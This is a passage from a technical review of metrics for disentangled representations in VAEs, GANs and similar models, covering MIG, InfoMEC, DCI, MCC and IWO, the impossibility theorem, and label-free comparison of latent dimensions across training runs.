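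The eight-level dimension has a gap of 0. In the three-dimensional example the gaps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, so MIG-sup is 0.53. Li and colleagues average only over "meaningful" dimensions, but they don't give a rule for choosing them, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out, and the choice can change the score a lot.

### Ratios: InfoMEC

InfoMEC is a set of three scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023. Their objection to gaps is that only the top two entries count. Suppose there are eight factors. A dimension that holds equal amounts of two of them has a gap of 0, and so does a dimension that holds equal amounts of all eight. InfoM, the modularity score, uses the largest entry's share of the row total instead:

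$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{\max_k T_{jk}}{\sum_k T_{jk}} - \frac{1}{K}}{1-\frac{1}{K}}$$

The share can't fall below $1/K$, so the outer subtraction and division stretch the result to run from 0 to 1. The dimension that mixes two of eight factors now gets 0.43, and the one that mixes all eight gets 0. InfoC, the compactness score, does the same for columns:

$$\text{InfoC} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{\max_j T_{jk}}{\sum_j T_{jk}} - \frac{1}{n}}{1-\frac{1}{n}}$$

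Both scores leave out inactive dimensions. A discrete dimension is inactive if its value never changes. Hsu and colleagues count a continuous dimension as inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the widest range.

In the example, the rows have shares of 1, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.93 and rescale to an InfoM of 0.87. The columns have shares of 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and rescale to an InfoC of 0.55. The table lists the rescaled value for each row or column.

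| Score | Property | Values before averaging | Score for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | compactness | colour 0.80, shape 0 | 0.40 |
| InfoC | compactness | colour 0.85, shape 0.25 | 0.55 |
| MIG-sup | modularity | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.53 |
| InfoM | modularity | 1, 0.6, 1 | 0.87 |

The two modularity scores differ mainly because of $Z_3$, which holds only 40% of the information about shape and none about the other factors. It is perfectly modular by definition, so InfoM gives it 1. MIG-sup gives it 0.4 because a gap depends on how much information the dimension holds as well as how far that information is confined to one factor.

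The compactness scores differ because of the shape factor. Two dimensions hold equal amounts of information about shape, so the mutual information gap for that factor is zero. InfoC for shape is still above zero because the third dimension holds no information about it.

Dividing by entropy also changes the score. $Z_2$ holds 0.2 bits of information about colour and 0.4 bits about shape, so without this division the share of its largest entry would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Ridgeway and Mozer did not divide by entropy when they computed their modularity score, so it gives more weight to factors with many values.

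No score read from this table shows how much of shape the whole code holds. If $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are copies of each other, the answer is 40%. If they identify the shape of different pictures, it could be 80%. InfoE, the explicitness score, therefore uses all the dimensions at once. It is the usable information about each factor, as a share of the loss without any input, averaged over factors:

$$\text{InfoE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y_k)}{L_{\mathcal{V}}(\varnothing)}$$

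Hsu and colleagues take $\mathcal{V}$ to be linear models, with logistic regression for discrete factors and linear regression for continuous ones. For a continuous factor, the ratio is $R^2$. A code can have a large entry in the table but contribute nothing to InfoE. This happens for shape in the one-dimensional toy code with squares at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8.

### DCI: importances in place of information

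Eastwood and Williams's 2018 DCI framework computes its table entries differently. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, their names for modularity, compactness and (roughly) explicitness.

1. For each factor, train a predictor on all the latent dimensions. The usual choices are a lasso (linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero) and a random forest (an average of many decision trees).
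2. Take from each predictor the importance $R_{jk}$ of dimension $j$ for factor $k$, scaled so that the importances for a factor add up to 1. For a lasso these are the sizes of the weights. For a forest they measure how much the splits on that dimension improve the prediction.
3. Compute how evenly each row and each column spreads its importance.
4. Turn the prediction error into the informativeness score, I.

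Step 3 uses entropy. With $P_{jk}$ as the entries of row $j$ rescaled to add up to 1,

$$D = \sum_j \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_k P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}\Big), \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\Big(1 + \sum_j R_{jk}\log_n R_{jk}\Big)$$

The weight $\rho_j$ is dimension $j$'s share of the total importance. If a predictor's importances were proportional to the entries in the example, D would be 0.81 and C would be 0.54, close to the values of InfoM and InfoC.

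The weights matter when a code has nearly empty dimensions. Adding a fourth dimension that holds 0.02 of colour and 0.02 of shape lowers InfoM from 0.87 to 0.65, because InfoM weights all dimensions equally. D falls only from 0.81 to 0.79, because the new dimension has a weight of about 2%.

A real predictor's importances need not follow the mutual information, because the predictor is trained on all the dimensions together and can ignore a redundant one. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code that stored each of four factors in two identical dimensions. The lasso used one copy and dropped the other, so C was a perfect 1.0. With a random forest, C was 0.7. InfoC would be 0.43 by its formula, and the MIG was 0.

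Carbonneau and colleagues still judged DCI with random forests the best all-round choice, provided the forests are tuned carefully. InfoMEC is partly a response to this need for tuning, since InfoM and InfoC use no trained predictor.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, extended the framework with two further scores. E, for explicitness, measures how powerful a predictor has to be before it reaches its best result. For each factor they train predictors of increasing capacity $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_T$, such as deeper trees or wider networks, and plot the loss against the capacity. Let $A_k$ be the area between this curve and its lowest loss, up to the capacity where it gets there. Then

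$$E_k = 1 - \frac{A_k}{\frac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell^*)}$$

where $\ell_b$ is the loss of an uninformed guess and $\ell^*$ the best possible loss. Take capacities of 1, 2 and 3, with $\ell_b = 1$ and $\ell^* = 0$. If the losses are 1, 0.5 and 0, the area is 1 and E is 0. If the loss is 0.1 at every capacity, E is 1, since extra power gains nothing, but I is only 0.9 because noise has destroyed some of the information.

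S, for size, is the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions. It is included because larger codes tend to score better. On MPI3D, a dataset of about a million photographs of a robotic arm with seven factors, autoencoders with 5 dimensions had an I of 0.75 and an E of 0.74. With 500 dimensions, these rose to 1.0 and 0.93, while S fell from 1.4 to 0.01.

Eastwood and colleagues also show what perfect scores imply when the importance measures are suitable and the code has as many dimensions as there are factors. If D, C and I are all 1, each dimension is a relabelled copy of one factor. If E is also 1 and the weakest predictor is linear, the copies are exact up to sign. If only I and E are 1, the code is an invertible linear mixture of the factors.

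### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers who study when a model can provably recover its factors usually report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It takes the absolute correlation between every dimension and every factor, matches each factor with a different dimension so that the total is as high as possible, and averages the matched values:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\text{corr}(Z_{\pi(k)}, Y_k)\big|$$

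Here $\pi(k)$ is the dimension matched with factor $k$. The MCC takes little compute and doesn't require estimating information, but it detects only relationships that are close to linear, or close to monotonic with rank correlation. For example, in the toy code with squares at positions 1, 4, 5 and 8, the correlation between position and shape is exactly 0. The MCC also doesn't measure what else the matched dimension contains, or anything in the unmatched dimensions.

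### Scoring a rotated space

The four warm pictures, with shape on one axis and lightness on the other, show how rotation affects the scores. After a 45-degree rotation, every entry in the table is 0.5.

| Score | Original axes | After 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| MIG and MIG-sup | 1 | 0 |
| InfoM and InfoC | 1 | 0 |
| InfoE | 1 | 1 |
| DCI: D and C | 1 | 0 |
| DCI: I | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |

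InfoE doesn't change because a linear rule can undo the rotation. The sum of the new coordinates is proportional to lightness, and their difference is proportional to shape.

The MCC declines slowly and is still 0.87 at 30 degrees. InfoM, computed without noise, is already 0 at that angle because each coordinate alone identifies the picture. An MCC of 0.7 or 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence of disentanglement than it looks.

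Experiments with larger codes show the same pattern, although the modularity scores rarely reach zero. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) scores a synthetic rotated representation at 0.17 for MIG, 0.40 for both D and C, and 1.00 for I. Eastwood and colleagues spread each factor of MPI3D evenly over all the dimensions, which in theory should make D and C 0. Small neural networks gave 0.13 and 0.22, with I and E at 1. Random forests gave an E of only 0.72 for the same code, because a tree splits on one dimension at a time and needs many splits to follow a diagonal boundary.

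### The scores of the quantised autoencoder

Hsu and colleagues introduced InfoMEC to test their quantised autoencoder (QLAE), which combines latent dimensions that each take one of ten values with a heavy training penalty on large network weights. They compared it with five other autoencoders on four datasets: Shapes3D, MPI3D, and two rendered sets from Nvidia, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. Every model had twice as many latent dimensions as the data had factors. For each model and dataset, they tuned one setting, then trained the best version five more times.

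On Shapes3D, QLAE had an InfoM of 0.95 and β-VAE had 0.59. Both had an InfoE of 0.99, meaning that a linear rule could read the factors almost perfectly from either code, so the codes differed almost entirely in how they arranged the information. Averaged over the four datasets, InfoM was 0.76 for QLAE and 0.59 for β-VAE, though the two tied on Falcor3D. Both the quantisation and the weight penalty raised InfoM. On Shapes3D, a plain autoencoder had an InfoM of 0.41, and QLAE without the penalty had 0.69.

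The same models also received DCI scores, so the two sets of metrics can be compared by how they rank the models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. On compactness, InfoC ranked β-VAE and β-TCVAE above QLAE, whereas C ranked QLAE first. Hsu and colleagues favor InfoC's ranking, arguing that the training objectives of β-VAE and β-TCVAE in effect reward compactness.

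They also worried that QLAE might suit these benchmarks too well, since the benchmarks' factors are discrete, like its code.

Two later papers reran QLAE and β-VAE alongside their own new models. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, replaced QLAE's separate lists of values with one list for all dimensions and added a penalty on dependence between dimensions. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, stored each property as a vector bound to a fixed key vector. Their models had InfoM scores of 0.84 and 0.85 on Shapes3D. The table gives the InfoM that each paper reports for the two older models, with QLAE first.

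| Dataset | Hsu and colleagues | Baykal and colleagues | Velasquez Olivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.66 / 0.54 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.37 |

β-VAE's Shapes3D scores barely move between papers, while QLAE's vary by 0.24. That is more than the margin by which either new model beat it. Baykal and colleagues used one network architecture for all their models and expected only minor deviations from published results. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also used their own architecture, with 1.5 dimensions per factor in place of 2. QLAE still beats β-VAE in eight of the nine comparisons, and the exception is on MPI3D, which comes in several versions. An InfoM of 0.85 in one paper and 0.95 in another, however, says little about which model is better.

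The metrics also conflict sharply in Baykal and colleagues' results. On Shapes3D, one variant of their model tied for the best D in the comparison, 0.91, but had the lowest InfoM, 0.49. Nearly empty dimensions that mix factors would produce this pattern, though the paper doesn't examine the cause.

### Why modularity usually comes first

Spare dimensions force a choice between perfect modularity and perfect compactness, and Hsu and colleagues choose modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues give a practical reason for the same choice, which is that compactness is worth measuring only if one number can describe each factor, and many factors people care about need several. A speaker's identity includes pitch, speech rate and much that even experts can't list. The lighting in a picture has a position, a direction, a colour, a size and an intensity.

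Someone who wants to change the speaker in a recording needs to know which dimensions encode the speaker and that those dimensions encode nothing else. Whether there are two such dimensions or six makes little difference, but a compactness score would be lower for each extra dimension.

Carbonneau and colleagues encoded four angles by their sines and cosines, which is a sensible code for angles, but its MIG was 0.0. The random-forest version of DCI gave the same code a disentanglement score of 1.0 and a completeness score of 0.7.

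Ridgeway and Mozer argue that a network trained to find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and may get stuck in a poor one, whereas allowing redundancy gives it many equivalent codes to find. They grant that compact codes are easier to interpret.

If a code represents every factor and has as many dimensions as there are factors, then a perfectly modular code must also be compact. The converse is false, because one dimension could hold two factors while another holds none.

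### The orthogonality objection

Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) criticise modularity in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, arguing that the standard scores are too strict because they require each factor to lie along a coordinate axis. They imagine circles that vary in size and shade. In one space, the directions for size and shade are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the axes. In another, the two directions are skewed towards each other, so the space cannot represent the largest light circles or the smallest dark ones. The skewed space gets higher disentanglement scores because its directions lie closer to the axes, even though only the diagonal space can represent every combination of size and shade.

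Geyer and colleagues propose a score that ignores the axes, importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO). For each factor they train a network that squeezes the code into fewer and fewer dimensions while still predicting the factor. This yields a set of perpendicular directions $b_l$, each with a weight $\alpha_l$ for how much the prediction suffers without it. For factors $j$ and $k$,

$$\text{IWO}(j,k) = 1 - \sum_{l,m}\sqrt{\alpha^{(j)}_l \alpha^{(k)}_m}\,\big(b^{(j)}_l \cdot b^{(k)}_m\big)^2$$

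IWO is 1 if the two factors use perpendicular directions and 0 if they use the same directions with the same weights. The warm pictures score 1 both before and after the 45-degree rotation. In a synthetic test with five factors, each spread over two of ten dimensions, a random rotation cut D from 0.99 to 0.21 and left IWO at 0.98.

They then took 2,160 trained VAEs from six datasets and measured how well three kinds of predictor could recover the factors from each code. The table shows how strongly D and IWO correlated with that performance, averaged over the datasets.

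| Predictor | D | IWO |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Random forests are the exception because their splits follow the axes, which is also why they did poorly with mixed codes. Without cars3d, where D correlated negatively with performance, D's correlation for forests rises to 0.84, compared with 0.47 for IWO.

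Eastwood and colleagues found something similar with 30 autoencoders and VAEs. Their E correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on new tasks, while D and C correlated much more weakly. Those tasks were linear mixtures of the factors or thresholds on single factors, so a measure of how easily the factors can be read was bound to predict performance on them.

The objection holds for anyone who passes the whole code to a predictor that can combine dimensions freely, because such a predictor learns to undo a rotation during training. It is weaker for someone who wants to edit a picture by changing one number, or to inspect a dimension and name it, because changing one number in a rotated code changes several factors.

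Geyer and colleagues reply that one can always rotate an orthogonal code until its factors lie on the axes. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise think one should look at a representation from the right "point-of-view" before scoring it. But finding the right rotation requires labels for at least some of the data, and the main reason to want a model that disentangles by itself is to avoid needing labels.

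## Comparing latent dimensions across models without labels

Most real datasets have no labels for their generative factors, so the remaining test of disentanglement is whether the same latent dimensions recur in separate training runs. Recurrence is stronger or weaker evidence depending on why the runs would agree.

### The impossibility theorem

The data alone can't make the runs agree on the right answer. Take two or more independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ that have a probability density. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ scramble these factors completely and still leave their joint distribution exactly as it was. "Completely" means that every new coordinate responds to every old one almost everywhere:

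$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The proof builds such a map in four steps.

1. Replace each factor's value by the probability of a value no greater than it. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each uniform value into a Gaussian one, with the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution.
3. Rotate the whole space, using a rotation matrix with no zero entries. Independent standard Gaussians form a round cloud, so they are still independent standard Gaussians after the turn.
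4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose two factors are already uniform between 0 and 1, and step 3 rotates the space by 45 degrees. The point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28) in step 2, (0.91, 0.91) in step 3 and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. If only the first factor rises, from 0.5 to 0.9, the end point moves to (0.97, 0.50). Changing one factor moved both new coordinates, yet the new coordinates are independent and uniform, like the factors.

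We can rewrite a decoder that generates pictures from $z$ as one that generates them from $f(z)$ by inverting $f$ first. Both decoders produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. An unsupervised method is trained only on the pictures, so it returns the same representation in both cases, and that representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of $z$ and $f(z)$.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a training method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that any successful method needs built-in assumptions about models, so that it settles on particular solutions, and about data, so that these solutions are the right ones.

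Locatello et al. (2019) trained more than 12,000 models to measure how much the assumptions in existing methods affect disentanglement. They used six VAE methods, six penalty strengths and fifty random starting points on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random starting point.

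Using labels to choose settings on one dataset helped little on another. When Locatello and colleagues chose the best settings using one metric on one dataset and retrained with a new random seed, the result did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the metric also changed. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and KL divergence, did not reliably identify the good runs either.

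### Why separate runs might agree

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, by Sunny Duan and colleagues, proposed in 2019 using agreement between runs to select models. The proposal relies on an assumption, adapted from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, that disentangled models resemble one another while each entangled model is entangled differently.

Support for the first half comes from Michal Rolinek and colleagues, who argued that a VAE behaves locally like principal component analysis (PCA). PCA describes a cloud of points by taking the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the amounts of variation differ, these directions are unique except for their signs.

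In a VAE, the counterpart of these directions is the effect of each latent dimension on the picture. A small change to one dimension changes the pixels in some pattern, and each column of the decoder's Jacobian $J$ is the pattern for one dimension. Rolinek and colleagues showed that the training objective pushes the columns to be perpendicular when the penalty has switched off some of the dimensions. The remaining dimensions then separate changes in the picture by how much they matter for reconstruction. Moving a sprite changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size should be encoded in different dimensions.

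The decoder's Jacobian factors as $J = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the sizes of the changes. In a well-disentangled VAE, $V$ only reorders the dimensions and flips signs, so two such models match after reordering and sign changes. In an entangled VAE, $V$ is a rotation that mixes dimensions and can differ from run to run.

The second half of the assumption has less support. Duan and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different hidden representations, and say there is little theory to explain this. Because Rolinek and colleagues had tested their account only on β-VAEs, Duan and colleagues checked six methods and found that five switched off dimensions as the account requires. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the posterior means.

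### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Their score, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), takes four steps.

1. Train models with several settings, and from several random starting points for each setting.
2. For each model, pick a number of others that have the same settings and different starting points.
3. Compare the model with each of these and compute a score for each pair.
4. Take the median of the pair scores as the model's UDR.

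Step 3 begins with a table $R$ that has a row for each dimension of one model and a column for each dimension of the other. The entries come from comparing the dimensions' posterior means over the same images. One version uses the absolute rank correlation. The other, which worked slightly better, trains a lasso to predict each dimension of one model from all the dimensions of the other and uses the absolute weights as entries.

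A pair of disentangled models should have one large entry in each row and each column. The pair score is

$$\text{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i + d_j}\left[\sum_b \frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right]$$

The outer sums include only informative dimensions, those whose average KL divergence from the prior is above 0.01, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of such dimensions in the two models. Each term is the largest entry in a row or column multiplied by that entry's share of the row or column total.

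Suppose two models each have two informative dimensions, and the rows of the table are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). The first column contributes $0.9 \times 0.9/1.0 = 0.81$ and the second $0.8 \times 0.8/0.9 = 0.71$. The rows give the same two numbers, so the score is their average, 0.76.

If every entry in the table is 0.7, each row and column contributes $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and the score is 0.35. Each dimension correlates equally strongly with both dimensions of the other model. This happens when one run aligns shape and lightness with its axes and another run learns the same space rotated by 45 degrees.

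Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models trained on dSprites, Shapes3D and cars3d. For each dataset, they used six methods, six settings per method and fifty random seeds per setting. On dSprites and Shapes3D, they compared UDR's rankings with those of four supervised metrics, including MIG and the D score of DCI. The average rank correlation was 0.54. It rose to 0.60 when they also compared models across settings, which they did for only a fifth of the models. The supervised metrics had a correlation of 0.67 with one another.

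On average, UDR ranks models almost as a supervised metric would. But the averages cover only three of the six methods, and the individual correlations vary widely. For β-TCVAE models, UDR's correlation with MIG was 0.40 on one dataset and 0.81 on the other.

UDR agreed least with D on β-VAEs trained on dSprites. To see which was right, the researchers made latent traversals, which are series of pictures decoded while one dimension changes and the others stay fixed. Models that UDR ranked high looked disentangled, while models that only D ranked high did not. This is weak evidence, since the researchers had proposed UDR themselves and judged the pictures by eye. UDR's rank correlation with the fairness of classifiers trained on the codes is firmer evidence. It was 0.8, compared with an average of 0.72 for supervised metrics.

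UDR needs at least a handful of runs for each setting. On dSprites, its correlation with one supervised metric rose from 0.51 with five comparisons per model to 0.61 with thirty, where it levelled off.

The score depends on the other models, so a single disentangled model among entangled ones scores low because no other model matches it. Comparing models with the same settings also moves their scores towards the group's average. Duan and colleagues therefore advise comparing models within a setting to choose the setting, and across settings to choose a model.

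### Agreement on a few factors

UDR also gives no credit for learning more factors. If two models have both learned only horizontal and vertical position, they match perfectly and score 1. If one of them has learned scale as well, its third dimension matches nothing, and the score falls to 4/5.

Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, saw the effect when they used UDR to steer training. They trained a population of VAEs and repeatedly replaced the lowest-scoring models with copies of the best, varying the copies' settings. The resulting high-scoring models agreed closely, but they had learned only the factors that change the most pixels, and further training added nothing. Their example model had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of 0.198 and a D of 0.210. MIG averages over all the factors, so on dSprites a perfect code for position alone could score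 at most 2/5.

To address this, they learned the factors in rounds. After each round they kept only the images on which the learned dimensions barely varied, so the next round had to find other factors. On dSprites the first round found the two positions, the second found scale, and the third found rotation and shape. They then used the codes from all rounds as substitute labels to train one final model. Its MIG and D were almost as high as those of a model trained with real labels. Both models still represented only position and scale on dSprites, so the gain came from cleaner dimensions, not from representing more factors.

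### Other scores for whole models

Zinan Lin and colleagues developed a similar score for GANs, ModelCentrality, in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019). It computes the FactorVAE score, a supervised metric, using another model's code in place of the labels.

1. Choose a factor, and draw a batch of images that share its value and differ in everything else.
2. Find the latent dimension that varies least over the batch, relative to its variation over the whole dataset.
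3. Repeat this for many batches, and assign each dimension to the factor for which it most often came out steadiest.
4. On new batches, record how often this assignment correctly identifies the shared factor.

ModelCentrality scores one model by treating another model's dimensions as the factors. A model that is close to many others has high centrality, and the experimenter selects the most central one. Lin and colleagues report that InfoGAN-CR models selected this way significantly outperformed earlier methods, including ones tuned with labels. The result reflects both the new training method and the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed. Centrality also depends on which other models are compared, so if most runs share an entangled solution, the most central model is entangled.

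Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, compare models by how they train rather than by the final result. They hypothesise that settings which favour disentanglement lead to similar training whatever the starting point. They record the decoder's internal activity for a fixed set of pictures at every pass through the data, and use it to compute how similar that activity is between pictures over time. They map the runs of one setting into a common space and measure the distance between each pair of runs. The average distance is the setting's score, and lower is better.

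With 25 runs per setting on dSprites, the resulting ranking had rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with three supervised metrics. With five runs, the correlations were 0.54 to 0.60. The relationship with these metrics is purely empirical, because the calculation does not consider latent dimensions individually. If one run's latent space is a rotated copy of another's, the decoder's first layer can undo the rotation, and all the activity after it is the same.

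Holtz and colleagues also found that label errors make supervised metrics less reliable, which is a good reason to want a score without labels. They corrupted some of the labels used to compute these metrics and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with those from the true labels. The mildest corruption, which changed 5 to 10% of the values, lowered the correlation to 0.86 for MIG and 0.69 for the metric introduced with β-VAE.

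### Grouping the dimensions themselves

A single score per model can hide how well individual dimensions match. Suppose two of ten dimensions match perfectly between two runs and contribute 1 each to the UDR, while the other eight contribute 0.2 each. The average is 0.36, the same as if all ten had matched poorly and contributed 0.36 each. Murphy and colleagues therefore compare individual dimensions without first grouping them by model. They also use the full posteriors, whereas UDR uses only the posterior means. Their procedure has five steps.

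1. Train fifty models that differ only in their starting points.
2. Fingerprint every dimension with the same 1,000 images, and drop those that hold 0.01 bits or less about the image.
3. Compute the NMI between every pair of the remaining dimensions, and convert it to a distance with $-\log \text{NMI}$.
4. Group the dimensions with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm.
5. From each group, take the dimension most similar on average to the others as its representative, and make latent traversals with it.

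OPTICS does not need the number of groups in advance. It orders the dimensions by always moving next to the one that is easiest to reach from those already visited, and records the distance of each step. Steps are short within a group of similar dimensions and long between groups, so groups appear as valleys in a plot of the distances. With the settings that Murphy and colleagues chose, a group needs at least 20 members. If each model contributes one dimension to a group, a pattern must recur in at least two fifths of the models to form a group.

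InfoGAN-CR has no posteriors, so each image's posterior was approximated by encoding the image, generating 256 new images from that code with new random values for the generator's remaining inputs, and fitting a Gaussian to the new images' codes.

| Ensemble of fifty models | Dimensions that recur |
|---|---|
| β-VAE on dSprites, β = 4 | scale, and little else |
| β-VAE on dSprites, β = 16 | horizontal position, vertical position, scale |
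| InfoGAN-CR on dSprites | horizontal position, vertical position, scale, shape |
| β-VAE on cars3d, β = 16 | seven kinds, three of which mix the camera's position with the car's identity |
| β-VAE on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | most clearly, shoes versus other clothing |
| β-VAE on celebA | most clearly, background colour |

On dSprites, runs with a weaker penalty had more informative dimensions but divided the information among them differently. A stronger penalty left fewer informative dimensions, and these were more similar across runs.

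The cars3d models changed in the same way as β rose from 1 to 16. At β = 1 and 2, each run divided the information differently. Common pieces began to form at β = 4 and were consistent across runs at β = 8 and 16. The dimensions' information about the three labelled factors, however, was already fairly consistent at β = 1 and 2. Comparing these runs only by their information about the labels would therefore have made them seem more alike than they were.

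Murphy and colleagues then checked whether the seven kinds were specific to β-VAE. They compared the seven representatives with the dimensions of fifty β-TCVAEs and fifty FactorVAEs and found recognisable counterparts in both. In several cases, however, FactorVAE's version held less information about the car's azimuth. Both methods also split one β-VAE dimension, which combined the car's colour with the tint of its windows, into two.

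Unlike the other datasets, Fashion-MNIST and celebA don't contain every combination of a few known factors. Only some of the latent dimensions learned from them recurred reliably across models. In celebA, two recurred very consistently, and a score for whole models would have hidden this by averaging over all dimensions.

Training fifty models per ensemble takes a lot of compute, but it is manageable with small VAEs. On the machine Murphy and colleagues used, training one QLAE took more than five hours, enough time to train ten β-VAEs.

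### Comparing what the decoders do

Correlations, lasso weights and NMI all compare the codes that encoders produce. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, argue that a dimension's meaning lies in its effect on the generated data, so one should compare decoders. For dimension $i$ of model $a$ and dimension $j$ of model $b$, they compute

$$I^{ab}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log|J^a_i| + \log|J^b_j| - \log|J^{ab}_{ij}|\big]$$

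Here $|J^a_i|$ is the length of the Jacobian column for dimension $i$, and $|J^{ab}_{ij}|$ is the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. That area is the product of the two lengths and the sine of the angle θ between them, so the quantity in brackets is $-\log \sin\theta$. It is 0 when the two dimensions change the picture in perpendicular ways, half a bit at 45 degrees, 1 bit at 30 degrees, and infinite when the two changes are parallel.

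Galperin and Köthe call this the manifold cross-pairwise mutual information. Despite the name, it measures angles between effects on the picture, not how much a code reveals about the input picture. It makes sense only if both Jacobians describe the same picture. The formula as printed uses one code $z$ for both models, but two separately trained decoders will generally turn the same code into different pictures.

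Galperin and Köthe tested their metrics on synthetic data with a known decoder, points scattered around a ten-dimensional torus. They trained two normalising flows, networks that can run exactly backwards. After ordinary training, the table of angles between the flow's dimensions and the true ones showed no structure. With an added penalty on dependence between dimensions, each dimension matched exactly one true dimension. This test compares a model with the truth, but comparing two trained models is harder to interpret. Galperin and Köthe say that their metrics cannot show whether a model has found the true factors or some other good representation.

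### Does agreement imply disentanglement?

That caveat applies to every method that relies on agreement. If separate runs find the same dimensions, something pushes them towards the same axes. The theorem implies that this includes the assumptions built into the training method. Those assumptions are the same in every run, so they can lead every run to the same mixture of factors.

By the PCA argument, this could easily happen. Suppose factor $s$ adds a pixel pattern $a$ and factor $c$ adds a pattern $b$, so that the picture is $x = s\,a + c\,b$. Suppose also that the factors are independent and have equal variance, and that the patterns are equally strong but overlap, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. The principal directions are then $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the coordinates along them are proportional to $s+c$ and $s-c$. These are the four warm pictures turned by 45 degrees.

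A linear VAE would find these coordinates every time. Holtz and colleagues recount earlier work showing that linear VAEs with independent noise recover the principal components exactly. Any two runs would therefore have a UDR of 1, and both would have a MIG of 0. The principal directions match the factors if the two patterns are perpendicular and differ in strength, and nearly match them if one pattern is much stronger than the other. In dSprites, position changes far more pixels than scale, which may be why agreement between runs works well as a guide there.

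The three mixed kinds of dimension in the cars3d models are a real example of this. In the traversals, two of them change the car's pose and colour together. Turning a car and repainting it alter many of the same pixels, so overlapping patterns are a plausible cause, though Murphy and colleagues did not test this.

The mixtures were also recognisable in β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, so agreement between methods does not rule them out either. Models trained by these methods in the released collection share the same network architecture and optimiser, so agreement between different architectures would be better evidence.

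Duan and colleagues were more favourable about cars3d, where they judged their top-ranked models to be disentangled by looking at traversals. A person looking at a few rows of cars can easily miss that a dimension holds a little information about the pose as well as the colour. Measuring the NMI between the dimension and the labels would reveal this.

Duan and colleagues defend agreement between models mainly by arguing that the labels are only one valid way of dividing up the data. A person may describe colour by hue and saturation, and a computer may store it as amounts of red, green and blue. Either description lets one vary the parts separately, but a supervised metric accepts only the description that matches the labels. Duan and colleagues therefore call a model disentangled if it recovers the independent factors of any plausible process that could have generated the data.

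This defence works for factors that models split, such as the car type in cars3d. Estermann and colleagues make the same point about their Shapes3D models, which used two dimensions for each of the three colours and scored lower on MIG as a result.

It works less well for the three mixed dimensions. If the definition required only independence, the theorem would make it useless, because every scrambled set of factors $f(z)$ is also independent and generates exactly the same pictures. The word "plausible" therefore has to exclude the scrambled sets, and the only obvious reason to exclude them is that a person can turn a car without repainting it. By that standard, a dimension that changes a car's orientation and color together is entangled, no matter how many runs reproduce it.

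Disagreement between models isn't conclusive evidence of entanglement either. One run could describe colour by hue and saturation, and another by red, green and blue. Both would be disentangled in Duan and colleagues' sense, but their dimensions would not match. According to the PCA argument, runs of a single VAE method should usually learn the same description, but β-VAE and FactorVAE differed in whether they represented window tint and car colour together.

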